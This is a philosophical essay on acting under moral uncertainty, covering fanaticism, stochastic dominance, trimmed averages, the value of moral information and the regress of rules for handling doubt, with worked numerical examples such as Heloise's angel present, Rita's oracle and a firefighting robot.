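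Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent who is unsure whether to be reckless handles her doubt by expected utility, any credence in recklessness makes her reckless. Suppose she has a credence of 0.99 in a timid theory, on which no life is worth more than 100, and 0.01 in a theory on which every happy year adds 1. A certain 100 years has an expected value of at most 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100, or 100. A one-in-a-million chance of y years has an expected value of at least 0.01 × 0.000001 × y, which exceeds 100 once y is above ten billion. She then prefers the gamble, even though nearly all her credence is in the timid theory, because that theory caps the value of a life and the other doesn't.

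### Ignoring small chances and capping value

The simplest remedy is to ignore any theory whose probability falls below some threshold. This would not help Idris unless the threshold were above one in a hundred, and nobody should ignore a 1 per cent chance of a house fire. With any threshold, a person could also avoid a theory by dividing it into less probable versions. If the threshold were one in a thousand, Idris could divide his view about ants into twenty versions, each with a credence of 0.0005, and ignore them all. Small chances also add up over time, so a person who always ignored them could end up with a large chance of disaster. Giving small probabilities less weight, as risk-weighted theories do, is not enough, because high enough stakes can make up for any weight above zero.

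Another remedy is to cap value, but some moral theories, such as total utilitarianism, have no cap of their own. Baker endorses Bradley Monton's argument that one can always imagine more orphans who need help, each of whom matters as much as those already counted.

The agent could instead apply a cap herself. Baker tries the function U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), which hardly changes small values and keeps all values between −100 and 100. If the worse option scores 0 on each of Idris's views, the playground's 10 becomes 9.97 and the nest's 10,000 becomes 100. The playground's expected value is then 0.99 × 9.97, or about 9.9, and the nest's is 0.01 × 100, or 1, so the playground now wins.

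The cap fails when both sides have high stakes. In Baker's example, an agent has a credence of 0.49 in a theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 0.51 in a theory on which the other is better by 10,000. She should surely choose the first option. But the cap reduces both figures to roughly 100, so the second option wins by about 51 to 49. A higher cap would fix this case but fail in others like it. Baker adds that an agent who takes doubt seriously should also doubt whether such caution is appropriate. If she gives some credence to the uncapped formula, and lets the size of the stakes count when she weighs the two formulas, the extreme theory regains its influence.

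The cap also brings back Greta's difficulty about levels. A value's position on the curve depends on where we set its theory's zero, and if we move that zero far enough, all the differences between that theory's values vanish.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney proposes a rule that doesn't use averages, under which an agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. For instance, a ticket that pays £2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays £1 if it lands heads, even though the second ticket is better when the coin lands heads. Idris may therefore choose either the playground, which gives him the better chance of reaching 10, or the nest, which gives him the only chance of reaching 10,000.

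By itself the rule is far too lenient because, like the axioms, it puts no limit on caution. Tarsney repairs it by appealing to background uncertainty: anyone who cares about the total value in the world is unsure how much of it exists independently of her choice. If this uncertainty is large enough, taking it into account can make a gamble dominate an alternative that it would not otherwise dominate.

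Suppose an act has an even chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving two people. It does good on average if p is above 0.25. Tarsney calculates that if the agent is 95 per cent sure that the background value is within 500 lives of zero, and extreme values do not become improbable too quickly, the act dominates doing nothing once p is above about 0.252. The rule is then almost as strict as expected value. If the act could instead save 2,000 people, it would do good on average if p were above 0.00025, but would dominate only if p were above about 0.003. Between those two probabilities, the agent may either act or do nothing.

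This separates ordinary risks from muggings without an arbitrary threshold. The drawback, which Tarsney admits is surprising at first, is that what we must do on Earth can depend on our uncertainty about distant galaxies. A similar oddity counted against timidity.

The repair is also harder to use for moral doubt, because the proofs require the background value to be independent of what the option yields. Idris's doubt breaks this condition, because ants counting as much as people would change the value of both the nest and nearly everything else on Earth. Even if the results carried over, they would probably not excuse him. Tarsney expects that, with realistic uncertainty about the universe, long shots would be sure to remain optional only if their probability were below about one in a billion, and Idris's credence is one in a hundred.

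### Equal say and trimmed averages

Normalisation stops fanaticism. If the theories are given equal ranges, Idris's playground wins by 0.99 to 0.01, however many ants there are. Baker objects that this ignores the stakes altogether. He imagines someone who divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion about taking it easy. She should surely put more of her time and money into helping people than into bowling, but normalisation gives the two equal weight.

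In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) look for a middle way. In their example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the room on the right. There is an even chance that four people are trapped behind a closed door on the left.

| | Utilitarian theory (0.99) | Deontological theory (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
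|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under the formula, the robot goes right, even though a theory with 99 per cent of the credence favours going left. Szabo and colleagues suggest trimming the average, as statisticians do with outliers. For each option, the robot sets aside the theories that assign it the lowest values, up to a total credence of k, and does the same with the highest. If k is 0.1, the deontological theory drops out and the robot goes left. Trimming as much as possible leaves the median value, weighted by credence.

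They also define fanaticism precisely. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would determine how the rule ranks the options. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k, however small. The trimmed average is k-fanatical only when k is larger than the share it trims, and the median is not k-fanatical for any k below a half.

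Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median ignores the stakes whenever one theory has more than half the credence. A worse fault is that it can permit an option that is no better on any theory and much worse on one. If Jane has a credence of 0.6 that animals do not matter, the foie gras and the risotto have the same median, so she may order the foie gras. Trimming also depends on how we count theories. With k at 0.1, it keeps a theory with a credence of 0.15, but if we divide that theory into two equal versions, it can remove one of them.

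Baker concludes that fanaticism counts heavily against maximising expected choiceworthiness, because externalism, My Favourite Theory and the moral parliament avoid it. Accepting fanaticism would make it a priority to search for theories with ever higher stakes, and Baker expects that search to lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

This is a real problem, but the rival views have serious problems too. By following My Favourite Theory, Farah chose a plan that was worse on both her theories, and externalism is no help to a person who can't tell which theory is true. Neither view covers the devil's tickets, which raise no moral doubt at all. Idris can at least question his own figures. One chance in a hundred is a lot to give the view that an ant counts as much as a person. If he decides that it deserves less than one in a thousand, he can build the playground, though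 a large enough nest would still rule it out.

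## Can factual and moral uncertainty go into a single calculation?

Idris was unsure whether ants matter, but he knew what the road would do to the nest. Most people with a moral doubt are also unsure of the facts. Mina, a third angler, shares the doubts of both anglers from the start. She has a credence of 0.5 that fish feel pain and a credence of 0.2 that a fish's pain matters morally.

An obvious way to handle both doubts is to list every combination of a factual state s and a moral theory T, and to average over the whole list. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives a formula of this kind:

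EC(A) = Σ P(s, T | A) × CW(A, s, T)

P(s, T | A) is the agent's credence that s and T are both true if she chooses A, and CW(A, s, T) is the choiceworthiness of A in state s under theory T. To use the formula, she must already have exchange rates between the theories.

Suppose a morning's fishing is worth 10 to Mina on either moral view, hurting the fish subtracts 300 if its pain matters, and going home is worth 0. The table shows the value of fishing in each combination, with the combination's probability in brackets.

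| | Fish pain matters | Fish pain does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Fish feel pain | −290 (0.1) | 10 (0.4) |
| Fish feel nothing | 10 (0.1) | 10 (0.4) |

Fishing has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.1 × (−290) + 0.9 × 10 = −20, so Mina should go home, even though she is 90 per cent sure that fishing would not be wrong.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* applies the same calculation to a man choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. It also covers theories that only rank options, using the example of a judge who can convict an innocent man, acquit him or order a retrial, when a crowd may riot if he goes free. She ranks the options under each of her moral theories, taking that risk into account, and then applies the Borda rule. With more realistic estimates of the risk, acquittal overtakes a retrial on two of her three theories,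 and the Borda rule favours acquittal. A reader replied that anyone who can rank risky acts consistently has already revealed something about how much better some outcomes are than others, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies. This is one more reason to doubt that many theories only rank options.

### When the two doubts come apart

Mina multiplied 0.5 by 0.2 to get a probability of 0.1 for the worst combination. That is correct only if learning which moral view is true would not change her opinion about what fish feel. Podgorski calls a moral doubt "quarantined" when resolving it would not change one's factual beliefs in this way, and he thinks most moral doubts are quarantined. For example, an economist who became convinced of utilitarianism would learn nothing from that about how much a tax cut will raise output.

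When moral doubt is quarantined, we can do the sum in two steps:

EC(A) = Σ P(T) × [Σ P(s | A) × CW(A, s, T)]

The sum in brackets runs over the factual states and gives a single theory's overall verdict on A. The outer sum averages these verdicts. Most rules for moral uncertainty work in two steps like this. One advantage is that we can replace the sum in brackets with a more cautious formula for any theory that requires caution about factual risk.

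But some beliefs about the facts depend on beliefs about value. Suppose a man believes that God made the best of all possible worlds. If he becomes convinced that a variety of intelligent species makes a world better, he should also become more confident that there is intelligent life on other planets.

Mina's two doubts could become linked in a more ordinary way. Suppose she sees her friend Ruth fishing. Ruth knows everything about fish, judges moral questions perfectly, and fishes if and only if it isn't wrong. Mina can now rule out the combination in which fish feel pain and their pain matters. Fishing is worth 10 in each of the other three combinations, so she should fish too.

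If Mina still does the calculation in two steps, she gets a different answer. Her credence that fish feel pain is now 4/9, and her credence that their pain matters is 1/9. Multiplying these gives the combination she has excluded a probability of 4/81, or about 5 per cent. Fishing then scores about −4.8, so she would go home to avoid a wrong she is certain she would not be committing.

### The angel's present

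In Podgorski's own example, an angel brings Heloise a birthday present and tells her that something good will happen if she opens it. She knows that the angel is honest and understands perfectly what is good. She hears a squeal from the box and realizes that it contains either an azzip or a buzzip, two rare creatures. She gives equal credence to two theories. On theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2, while on theory B the values are reversed.

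Heloise should obviously open the box. If theory A is true, it must contain an azzip, and if theory B is true, it must contain a buzzip, so she is certain to gain 1. But without assuming either theory, she thinks the two creatures equally likely. The two-step sum uses those probabilities, so on each theory the value of opening the box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2), or −0.5. Leaving it shut is worth 0, so by this calculation she should leave it shut, even though opening it is certain to be better.

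Now suppose that a devil, equally honest and well informed, brings a similar box and says that something bad will happen if she opens it. Her credences about the creatures and the theories are the same as before, so opening this box also scores −0.5. My Favourite Theory also gives the same verdict on both boxes. Even dominance fails if we apply it to the theories' overall verdicts, because leaving the angel's box shut is better according to both theories.

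Podgorski's remedy is to evaluate each theory's verdict on the supposition that the theory is true. Russell calls the result expected conditional choiceworthiness:

ECC(A) = Σ P(T) × [Σ P(s | A, T) × CW(A, s, T)]

The only change is that the probability of each state depends on T as well as A. The angel's present scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the devil's scores −2. The same change repairs My Favourite Theory and dominance. We already used it to judge Farah's plans, when we took the probability of the news given that each theory was true.

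By the definition of conditional probability, P(s, T | A) equals P(T | A) × P(s | A, T). If choosing A is not evidence for or against a moral theory, P(T | A) equals P(T), so the conditional formula is the sum over pairs written in another way. The problem arises only when someone splits that sum into two steps without checking that the factual and moral uncertainties are independent.

### Can an externalist accept the present?

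Podgorski uses the two presents to argue against externalism, the view that a person's moral doubts do not affect what she ought to do. An externalist who considers only the moral truth and Heloise's beliefs about the creatures must give her the same advice about both boxes.

He could instead estimate the facts by supposing that the *true* theory is true. Podgorski replies with a story about Huck, who is almost certain that property rights are inviolable, and Tom, a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure. In the story, Tom's theory is true. Tom wants them to steal a book that they both believe contains all the moral truths. If the book agrees with Tom, he will be pleased, and if it doesn't, he will go on a rampage and make the townspeople miserable. Supposing that Tom's theory is true, the book will almost certainly agree with him, so on this approach Huck ought to help steal it. But Huck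 expects the theft to be wrong and to end in misery, and it is hard to see what decent motive he could have for helping.

Robinson thinks the externalist has an easier solution, which is for Heloise to ignore the creatures and rely on what the angel told her. In Robinson's parallel case without moral doubt, someone offers you a pie from a strange bakery. You can see that it is either an "azzi" or a "buzzi" pie. One kind is delicious (worth 1) and the other is full of exploding ink (worth −2), but you don't know which is which. Going by the names alone, eating the pie has an expected value of −0.5. If it comes from a friend who gives you good pies 90 per cent of the time, the expected value is 0.7, and if it comes from an enemy who gives you bad ones just as often, it is −1.7. Robinson concludes that Podgorski's externalist has left out an important fact.

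This reply works for the presents, but it is awkward for an externalist such as Weatherson. Heloise would be opening the box only because something good will happen, whatever it is, and that is close to the motive he calls a fetish. Robinson also accepts that moral doubt can affect what we ought to do by changing our beliefs about the facts. If you have an urgent message for Podgorski's wise friend, who spends her Saturdays on the worthiest cause, your doubts about which cause is worthiest affect your beliefs about where she is. Robinson's externalist can say only that the best procedure for deciding where to go uses those beliefs about her location and makes no direct use of your moral doubts. That position is coherent but weaker than the claim that moral doubt makes no difference.

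### Credences that change with the circumstances

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, combine facts and values differently, by adjusting an agent's moral credences to its circumstances. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country can save either a store of insulin in one room or an unconscious patient in another. The case for saving the insulin depends on a forecast that the blockade will last, and the robot has too little time and computing power to forecast well. They therefore reduce the robot's credence in any theory that has to rely on such forecasts, and they do this separately for each room.

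In one version, the robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which relies on moral rules and calculates consequences only when no rule applies. A rule about saving lives covers the patient, so the two-level theory needs no calculation for the right-hand room. Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence by 0.1 for the other three combinations of theory and room, then rescale the credences for each room so that they add up to 1.

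| | Credence for left room | Value of left room | Credence for right room | Value of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although the left-hand room is better on both theories. This breaks the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that is better on every theory must be better overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness can break the principle under both adjustment methods they consider.

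They regard the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. By their account, each department at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of its female applicants than of its male applicants, but the university as a whole admitted a larger share of men because women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. In the robot's case, the theory with low values gets most of the weight for the left-hand room, and the theory with high values gets most of the weight for the right-hand room.

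Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not necessarily a fault, but it looks more like a fault in the adjustment. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's values, they become 1 and 0. The left-hand room then scores higher, 1 to 0, although we have only moved an arbitrary zero. Admission rates have a real zero, so nobody could reverse the Berkeley figures this way. If each theory had a single credence, moving a zero would change both rooms' scores equally.

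A poor forecast also creates uncertainty about the facts. In the sum over pairs, it affects the probability that the blockade will last, and the robot does not need to change its credence in any moral theory. Szabo and Modgil offer their two methods as simple examples and do not claim that agents ought to adjust their credences by either one.

### What is moral information worth?

Before choosing, people can often look for more information. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem about when this is worthwhile. If information is free, and a person is certain to respond to it by maximising expected utility, she can never expect to do worse by getting it:

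Σ P(e) × max EU(A | e) ≥ max EU(A)

Here e stands for each thing she might learn, and "max" means the value of her best option. The result holds because the expected utility of any one option is the average of its expected utilities after each possible e. If she can choose a different option for each e, she does at least as well on average as she would by sticking to one. If a test could show Jill which of drugs B and C was the cure, she could expect a utility of 100 instead of the 90 she gets from drug A, so she should be willing to give up as much as 10 units for the test.

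MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information in the same way. They use the term for anything, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition, that should change a person's credence in a basic moral claim. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of deciding with the information minus that of deciding without it.

In one example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Every $100 spent on preventing malaria buys one year of healthy human life, while every $100 spent on campaigns against cages lets 3,800 hens live outside a cage for a year. She is 99 per cent sure that living outside a cage has no value for the hens, and has a 1 per cent credence that each hen's year outside a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year.

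- Malaria: 100,000 human years
- Hens: 0.01 × 3.8 million = 38,000 human years

On her present credences, she should choose malaria. If she could find out the truth about hens, she would have a 99 per cent chance of still choosing malaria and gaining nothing, and a 1 per cent chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million human years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 human years, which is what $3.7 million spent on preventing malaria would achieve. If she had to pay for the information out of her $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million on it.

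Their other example is a student who could spend forty years either as a lawyer, supporting her family, or as an aid worker, saving a hundred strangers. She is 95 per cent sure that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that they matter equally. The same method implies that she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen of the forty years studying ethics, if that would settle the question.

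These figures are upper limits because they give the value of certainty, which no seminar can provide. They also depend heavily on the credences. If the head of the foundation had a credence of 0.1 per cent that the hens' conditions matter, the information would be worth only $370,000. Still, MacAskill and colleagues observe that foundations almost never spend money on moral questions, and they should probably spend some.

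### Rita and the oracle

Russell shows that someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness using the two-step sum should sometimes turn down free moral information.

Rita can keep a sticker, which is worth 32 to her, or stake it on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads she wins a mug worth 96, and if it lands tails she gets nothing. She thinks two theories of rational choice are equally likely to be correct. One is expected utility theory. The other is risk-weighted expected utility theory, a rule for cautious people that the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended. It arranges the possible utilities from lowest to highest, u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, and calculates:

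REU = u₀ + r(p₁) × (u₁ − u₀) + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of getting at least u₁, p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Rita's r(p) is p², so an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25. The gamble is then worth 0.25 × 96 = 24, and she should keep the sticker. Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth 48, and she should take it.

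An infallible oracle offers to tell her, for free, which theory is correct. Once she knows, she will gamble if expected utility theory is correct and keep the sticker if the cautious theory is. Consulting the oracle therefore gives her a 1/4 chance of 96, a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 1/2 chance of 32. On the cautious theory, this is worth (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64, or 22.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Expected choiceworthiness | With each theory supposed true |
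|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Consult the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

The oracle has the lowest expected choiceworthiness of the three options, and it is worse than gambling according to both theories. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to people who are certain to maximise expected utility. Rita isn't certain to do so, since she might learn that she should be cautious and then keep the sticker.

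The problem, as with the angel's present, is that the result of consulting the oracle depends on which theory is true. The score of 40 on expected utility theory includes the possibility that the oracle rejects that theory and Rita keeps the sticker. Keeping it would be a mistake by the theory's standards, but if the oracle rejects the theory, those standards are wrong. If we suppose each theory true when we apply it, consulting the oracle is worth 48 on expected utility theory, because Rita will gamble, and 32 on the cautious theory, because she will keep the sticker. The average is 40, so consulting the oracle ranks first.

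Rita's doubt is about rationality, but Greta could have the same doubt about whether to be cautious with climbers' lives. Russell also proves a general result that covers disagreements about value. Consulting such an oracle is always at least as good as choosing without it exactly when the agent's rule satisfies dominance, where options are compared supposing each theory true in turn. If consulting it must also be strictly better unless one option is already sure to be best, the rule must let every theory at least break ties. This added requirement rules out externalism and the simplest form of My Favourite Theory, but not Gustafsson and Torpman's version, which uses other theories to break ties.

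Their version fails if *partial* moral information, such as learning only that one theory is false, must also have value. The agent must then rank options by adding up one number for each theory. The numbers have to preserve each theory's ranking, but they need not match its own scale or be proportional to her credence in it. Like Riedener's theorem, this result requires the agent to have exchange rates but doesn't determine what they are.

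### Rico and the coin

Russell proves that moral information and factual information cannot both always have value if the agent thinks that it might be rational to be averse to risk. In his example, Rico is unsure between the same two theories as Rita, and whenever he applies a theory he supposes that it is true. He can keep 23 for certain or accept a gamble whose outcome depends on two fair coins and on which theory is correct.

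| How the coins land | Probability | Gamble if the cautious theory is true | Gamble if expected utility theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show heads | 1/4 | 96 | 23 |
| Only the first shows heads | 1/4 | 0 | 23 |
| The first shows tails | 1/2 | 32 | 23 |

On expected utility theory, the gamble is worth exactly as much as the 23. On the cautious theory it is worth 22, by the same calculation as for Rita's oracle. The gamble is worse on one theory and no better on the other, so by dominance Rico should keep the 23.

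Now suppose Rico can look at the first coin for free before he decides. On the cautious theory, the gamble is worth 24 (0.25 × 96) if the coin shows heads and 32 if it shows tails. Both figures are above 23, and the two options are still tied on expected utility theory, so he should gamble whatever he sees. Looking therefore leads to the same result as accepting the gamble straight away. He already considers that worse than keeping the 23, so he should keep it and refuse to look.

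Cautious theories are known to imply that a person should sometimes refuse free facts. Russell's point is that this can also be true for someone who doesn't accept a cautious theory. If moral information is always to have value, Rico's rule must give every theory at least the power to break ties. Rico should then sometimes refuse free facts because of a theory that he only suspects may be true. Russell describes three possible lessons. We could stop insisting that moral information always has value, or accept that people in moral doubt should sometimes avoid facts. Or, since each principle undermines the other, we could take the conflict as support for theories that permit us to avoid information. He does not know which is right.

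The conflict does not arise for people whose theories disagree only about how valuable outcomes are, such as the head of the foundation, who is unsure about hens. For her, the sum over pairs gives value to both kinds of information, since Good's proof still works if we replace his factual states with pairs of a state and a theory. But that sum averages the values of outcomes and leaves out each theory's attitude to risk. If Rico used it, he would never refuse to look at a coin, but he would also ignore an oracle that told him to be cautious.

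## What if one is unsure which rule to follow?

Just as Rita was unsure which theory of rational choice was correct, people can be unsure which rule for moral uncertainty is correct. Under the expected choiceworthiness formula, the lottery winner should give her money to the malaria charity, which scores 424 against 40 for her relatives. Under My Favourite Theory, she should help her relatives, because the family theory is more likely and scores them 60 against 40 for the charity. Suppose she has a credence of 0.4 in the formula and 0.6 in My Favourite Theory.

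She could follow the likelier rule and help her relatives. Or she could average again, using the values each rule gives her options:

- Charity: 0.4 × 424 + 0.6 × 40 = 193.6
- Relatives: 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52

Averaging favours the charity and following the likelier rule favours her relatives, so the original disagreement is now between two methods of choosing. If she doesn't know which method to use, she needs another rule for that doubt, then another for doubt about that rule, and so on.

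Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, uses this regress to argue that at least one rule must apply even to people who doubt it. If a rule applied to a person only once she had dealt with her doubts about it, then whenever she had some credence in a rival rule that forbids what the first permits, she would need a higher rule to decide between them. But a reasonable person has at least a little doubt about the rules at every level, so no rule would ever permit her to do anything. That is absurd, even for an imaginary reasoner who loses nothing by thinking for as long as she likes.

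### Where to stop

Weatherson uses the regress to argue against the whole search for rules about moral doubt. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he argues that anyone who theorises about choice will end up judging people by a standard they may "in good faith and something like good conscience, sincerely reject". A rule for moral doubt has this fault as much as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism does. Weatherson compares people who want a standard without it to Ponce de León, who supposedly searched for the fountain of youth. If we must impose some standard on people who doubt it, we could simply impose the moral truth.

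In *Should you look before you leap* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Sepielli shows why this is awkward for someone who offers such rules. Suppose you are unsure what is right, and a philosopher named Tim tells you to use rule A. You then tell him you are unsure about rule A. If Tim replies that he has already answered you, he could have said the same when you were first unsure what was right. If he instead offers a higher rule, it may conflict with A, and you will want to know which to follow.

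Uncertainty about facts leads to the same regress. Suppose a colleague half persuades Jill, the doctor with three drugs, that she should always prescribe whatever is most likely to be best. Jill now doubts expected utility theory, and she could go on to doubt any rule for settling that doubt. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that her ignorance about the drugs is irrelevant to what she ought to do. Most of us would say that she should still prescribe drug A and that her colleague gave her bad advice.

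The regress seldom seems fatal here because decision theorists offer expected utility theory as the correct response to limited information, whether or not the agent agrees with it or has even heard of it. The alternative is very unattractive, since a standard that took no account of Jill's ignorance would require only that she prescribe the cure. Weatherson condemns Carla for using a bottle that might contain arsenic, and presumably she could not escape blame by doubting that small risks matter. So he too accepts a standard that takes account of one kind of ignorance but not of doubts about the standard itself.

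Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can make the same move one level higher. The regress shows that we have to stop somewhere, but not where. Weatherson needs his other objections, such as the charge of fetishism, to justify stopping before moral uncertainty.

Tarsney would take account of moral doubt but not of doubt about which rule to follow. He thinks that being rational means responding well to one's beliefs about one's reasons for acting. The lottery winner's suspicion that she owes something to her relatives is such a belief, whereas her suspicion that My Favourite Theory is the correct rule is a belief about rationality and so doesn't count. Tarsney uses maximising expected choiceworthiness as his working example of a rule that applies to her even if she rejects it.

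He also argues that people must be able to make mistakes about rationality. Suppose a person could be required to do something only if she thought it at least 50 per cent likely that she was required to do it. A woman who thought it 47 per cent likely that she must help her relatives could then deduce, with certainty, that she need not. It is hard to believe that she could settle the question just by noticing that her credence was slightly below the threshold.

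This is a principled place to stop, but the boundary can be hard to find. Greta may suspect that she should be cautious with the climbers' lives without knowing whether morality or rationality requires it. Her suspicion counts if it is about morality but not if it is about rationality, so she has to know which it is, and she may be unable to find out. Sophie had a similar problem with the chickens.

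### A later leap

In his own reply to the regress, Sepielli distinguishes conscious doubt from unconscious doubt. He can play an A7 chord on a guitar without thinking, although he wouldn't bet his life on what the strings are. On a banjo, his doubt is conscious, and he has to stop and work the chord out. Only conscious doubt makes a person look for a rule, and it stops after a level or two of the regress.

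He accepts that this explains how we manage to act but not how we avoid being reckless. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether it is acceptable to give your child a certain medicine. If coffee then makes her confident enough to write the prescription, your child is no safer than if she had written it while still in doubt.

Sepielli therefore makes a more modest claim in The Philosophers' Magazine, that rules for handling doubt postpone recklessness without eliminating it. A person who acts on a moral doubt without considering any rules is usually following one anyway, such as doing whatever seems most likely to be right. Once she notices that other rules are plausible, acting on that one alone would give no weight to views she now thinks may be correct. If she combines the rules instead, she still assumes some way of combining them, but she has taken more of her uncertainty into account. On this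 view, she can become more rational by addressing a further level of uncertainty, even though she can never address every level.

He uses Good's theorem about the value of free information to support the advice to keep thinking. This support is weaker than it looks because the theorem does not cover people who, like Rita, doubt the rules. Thinking also takes time, which a doctor with a waiting patient may not have. Tarsney objects that, on Sepielli's view, nobody can ever fully meet the demands of rationality. He finds this believable for people with limited time, but not for an ideal reasoner who could consider every level without using time or effort.

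### When the levels converge

The regress would do little harm if the rules came closer together at each level, and Philip Trammell has proved that they do under certain conditions. Greta's choice is a simple illustration. She has equal credence in two moral theories. Option A is worth 4 on both, while option B is worth 10 on one and 0 on the other.

Suppose she is also evenly split between a rule that takes the average and a cautious rule that takes the midpoint between the average and the worst value. At level 1, she applies both rules to the values her moral theories give option B. At each later level, she applies both rules to the two results from the previous level.

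| Level | B's value by averaging | B's value by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.125 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 3.32 |

Option A stays at 4 throughout. At level 1, averaging favours B and the cautious rule favours A. From level 2 onwards, both favour A. The gap between the two values of B shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step, and both values approach 3⅓. Greta can therefore choose A without ever deciding which rule is correct. (If A were worth exactly 3⅓, the two rules would disagree at every level, and she would have to work out the limit to see that the options tie.)

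Tarsney's conditions require the agent to take only finitely many rules seriously at each level. Every rule must give every option a numerical value on a scale shared by all the rules. Every rule must also be "compromising", meaning that the value it gives an option lies strictly between the highest and lowest values that option received at the level below, unless those are already equal. The range of values then keeps shrinking from level to level.

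A range can keep shrinking without converging to zero, as when a gap falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 and never goes below 1. To rule this out over the finite levels (1, 2, 3 and so on), the proof needs two more assumptions. The agent must have the same credences in the same rules at every level, and small changes in a rule's inputs must produce only small changes in its output. Without these assumptions, convergence may require levels beyond all the finite ones.

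The condition about compromise fails most easily. Suppose Greta has a credence of 0.99 in averaging and 0.01 in judging each option by its worst value. At level 1, B scores 5 by averaging and 0 by its worst value. The worst-value score stays at 0, so the averaging score falls by 1 per cent with each further level. By level 24 it is below 4, and it keeps falling towards 0. The levels therefore converge on the verdict of a rule that Greta thinks is almost certainly false. If she also gives some credence to judging options by their best value, B's values range from 0 to 10 at every level and never converge.

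Several familiar rules fail the conditions. My Favourite Theory does not compromise between theories, because it takes its value from only one, and My Favourite Option seems to supply no suitable numbers. The shared scale requires both a common zero and the exchange rates that sceptics deny. Tarsney adds that an ideal reasoner should probably take infinitely many rules seriously, with no limit on the values they assign, and this too can prevent convergence.

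Trammell's proof shows that a person can be unsure at every level and still have a definite answer. But someone who gives no credence to uncompromising rules is certain of something important about rules, and the regress began with the idea that such certainty is hard to reach.

### A competitor instead of a referee

Russell questions the idea that the rule for handling doubt about moral theories or theories of choice sits at a level above them. He points out that ordinary theories of choice already cover doubts about themselves. Suppose Rita is offered a bet that wins her 10 if the oracle announces that the cautious theory is correct, but loses her 2 if it announces expected utility theory. She has equal credence in each, so the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. By expected utility theory, she should take the bet, even though it pays only if that theory is false.

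Both of Rita's theories implied that she should not consult the oracle. If she should consult it, both theories are wrong, and the correct one must be a third that gives weight to what each of the others would favour if it were true. Because this third theory competes with the other two, doubt about it is also doubt about which theory is correct, and does not require a further level.

The third theory can even appear on its own list. Suppose Rita has a credence of 0.4 in each of the original theories and 0.2 in a theory that averages all three, including itself. Her gamble is worth 48 on expected utility theory and 24 on the cautious one. If x is its value on the averaging theory, then:

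x = 0.4 × 48 + 0.4 × 24 + 0.2x

This gives x = 36, the same value as when she divided her credence equally between the first two theories. The equation has exactly one solution, even though the definition looks circular.

Russell ends the regress by agreeing with externalists on one point, that the correct way of combining theories applies to Rita whether or not she believes in it. Her doubts about other ways make no difference. He also accepts that people often cannot know for sure what they ought to do. His position is coherent, but the correct rule may be as hard to find as the moral truth, which will disappoint anyone who wanted a rule for moral doubt because that truth was out of reach.

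### Deliberation without a fixed rule

The rules disagree often enough to matter in practice, so van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, questions the search for a single rule. He considers decisions that expose other people to risk. In his example, a government that takes three moral theories seriously is deciding whether to impose a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic.

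| | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

The formula and My Favourite Theory favour a full lockdown. The Borda rule and comparing the options two at a time both favour a partial one. If the government chooses the option with the best worst score, it should not lock down at all. If it chooses the option most likely to be permissible, a full lockdown ties with none on van de Poel's figures.

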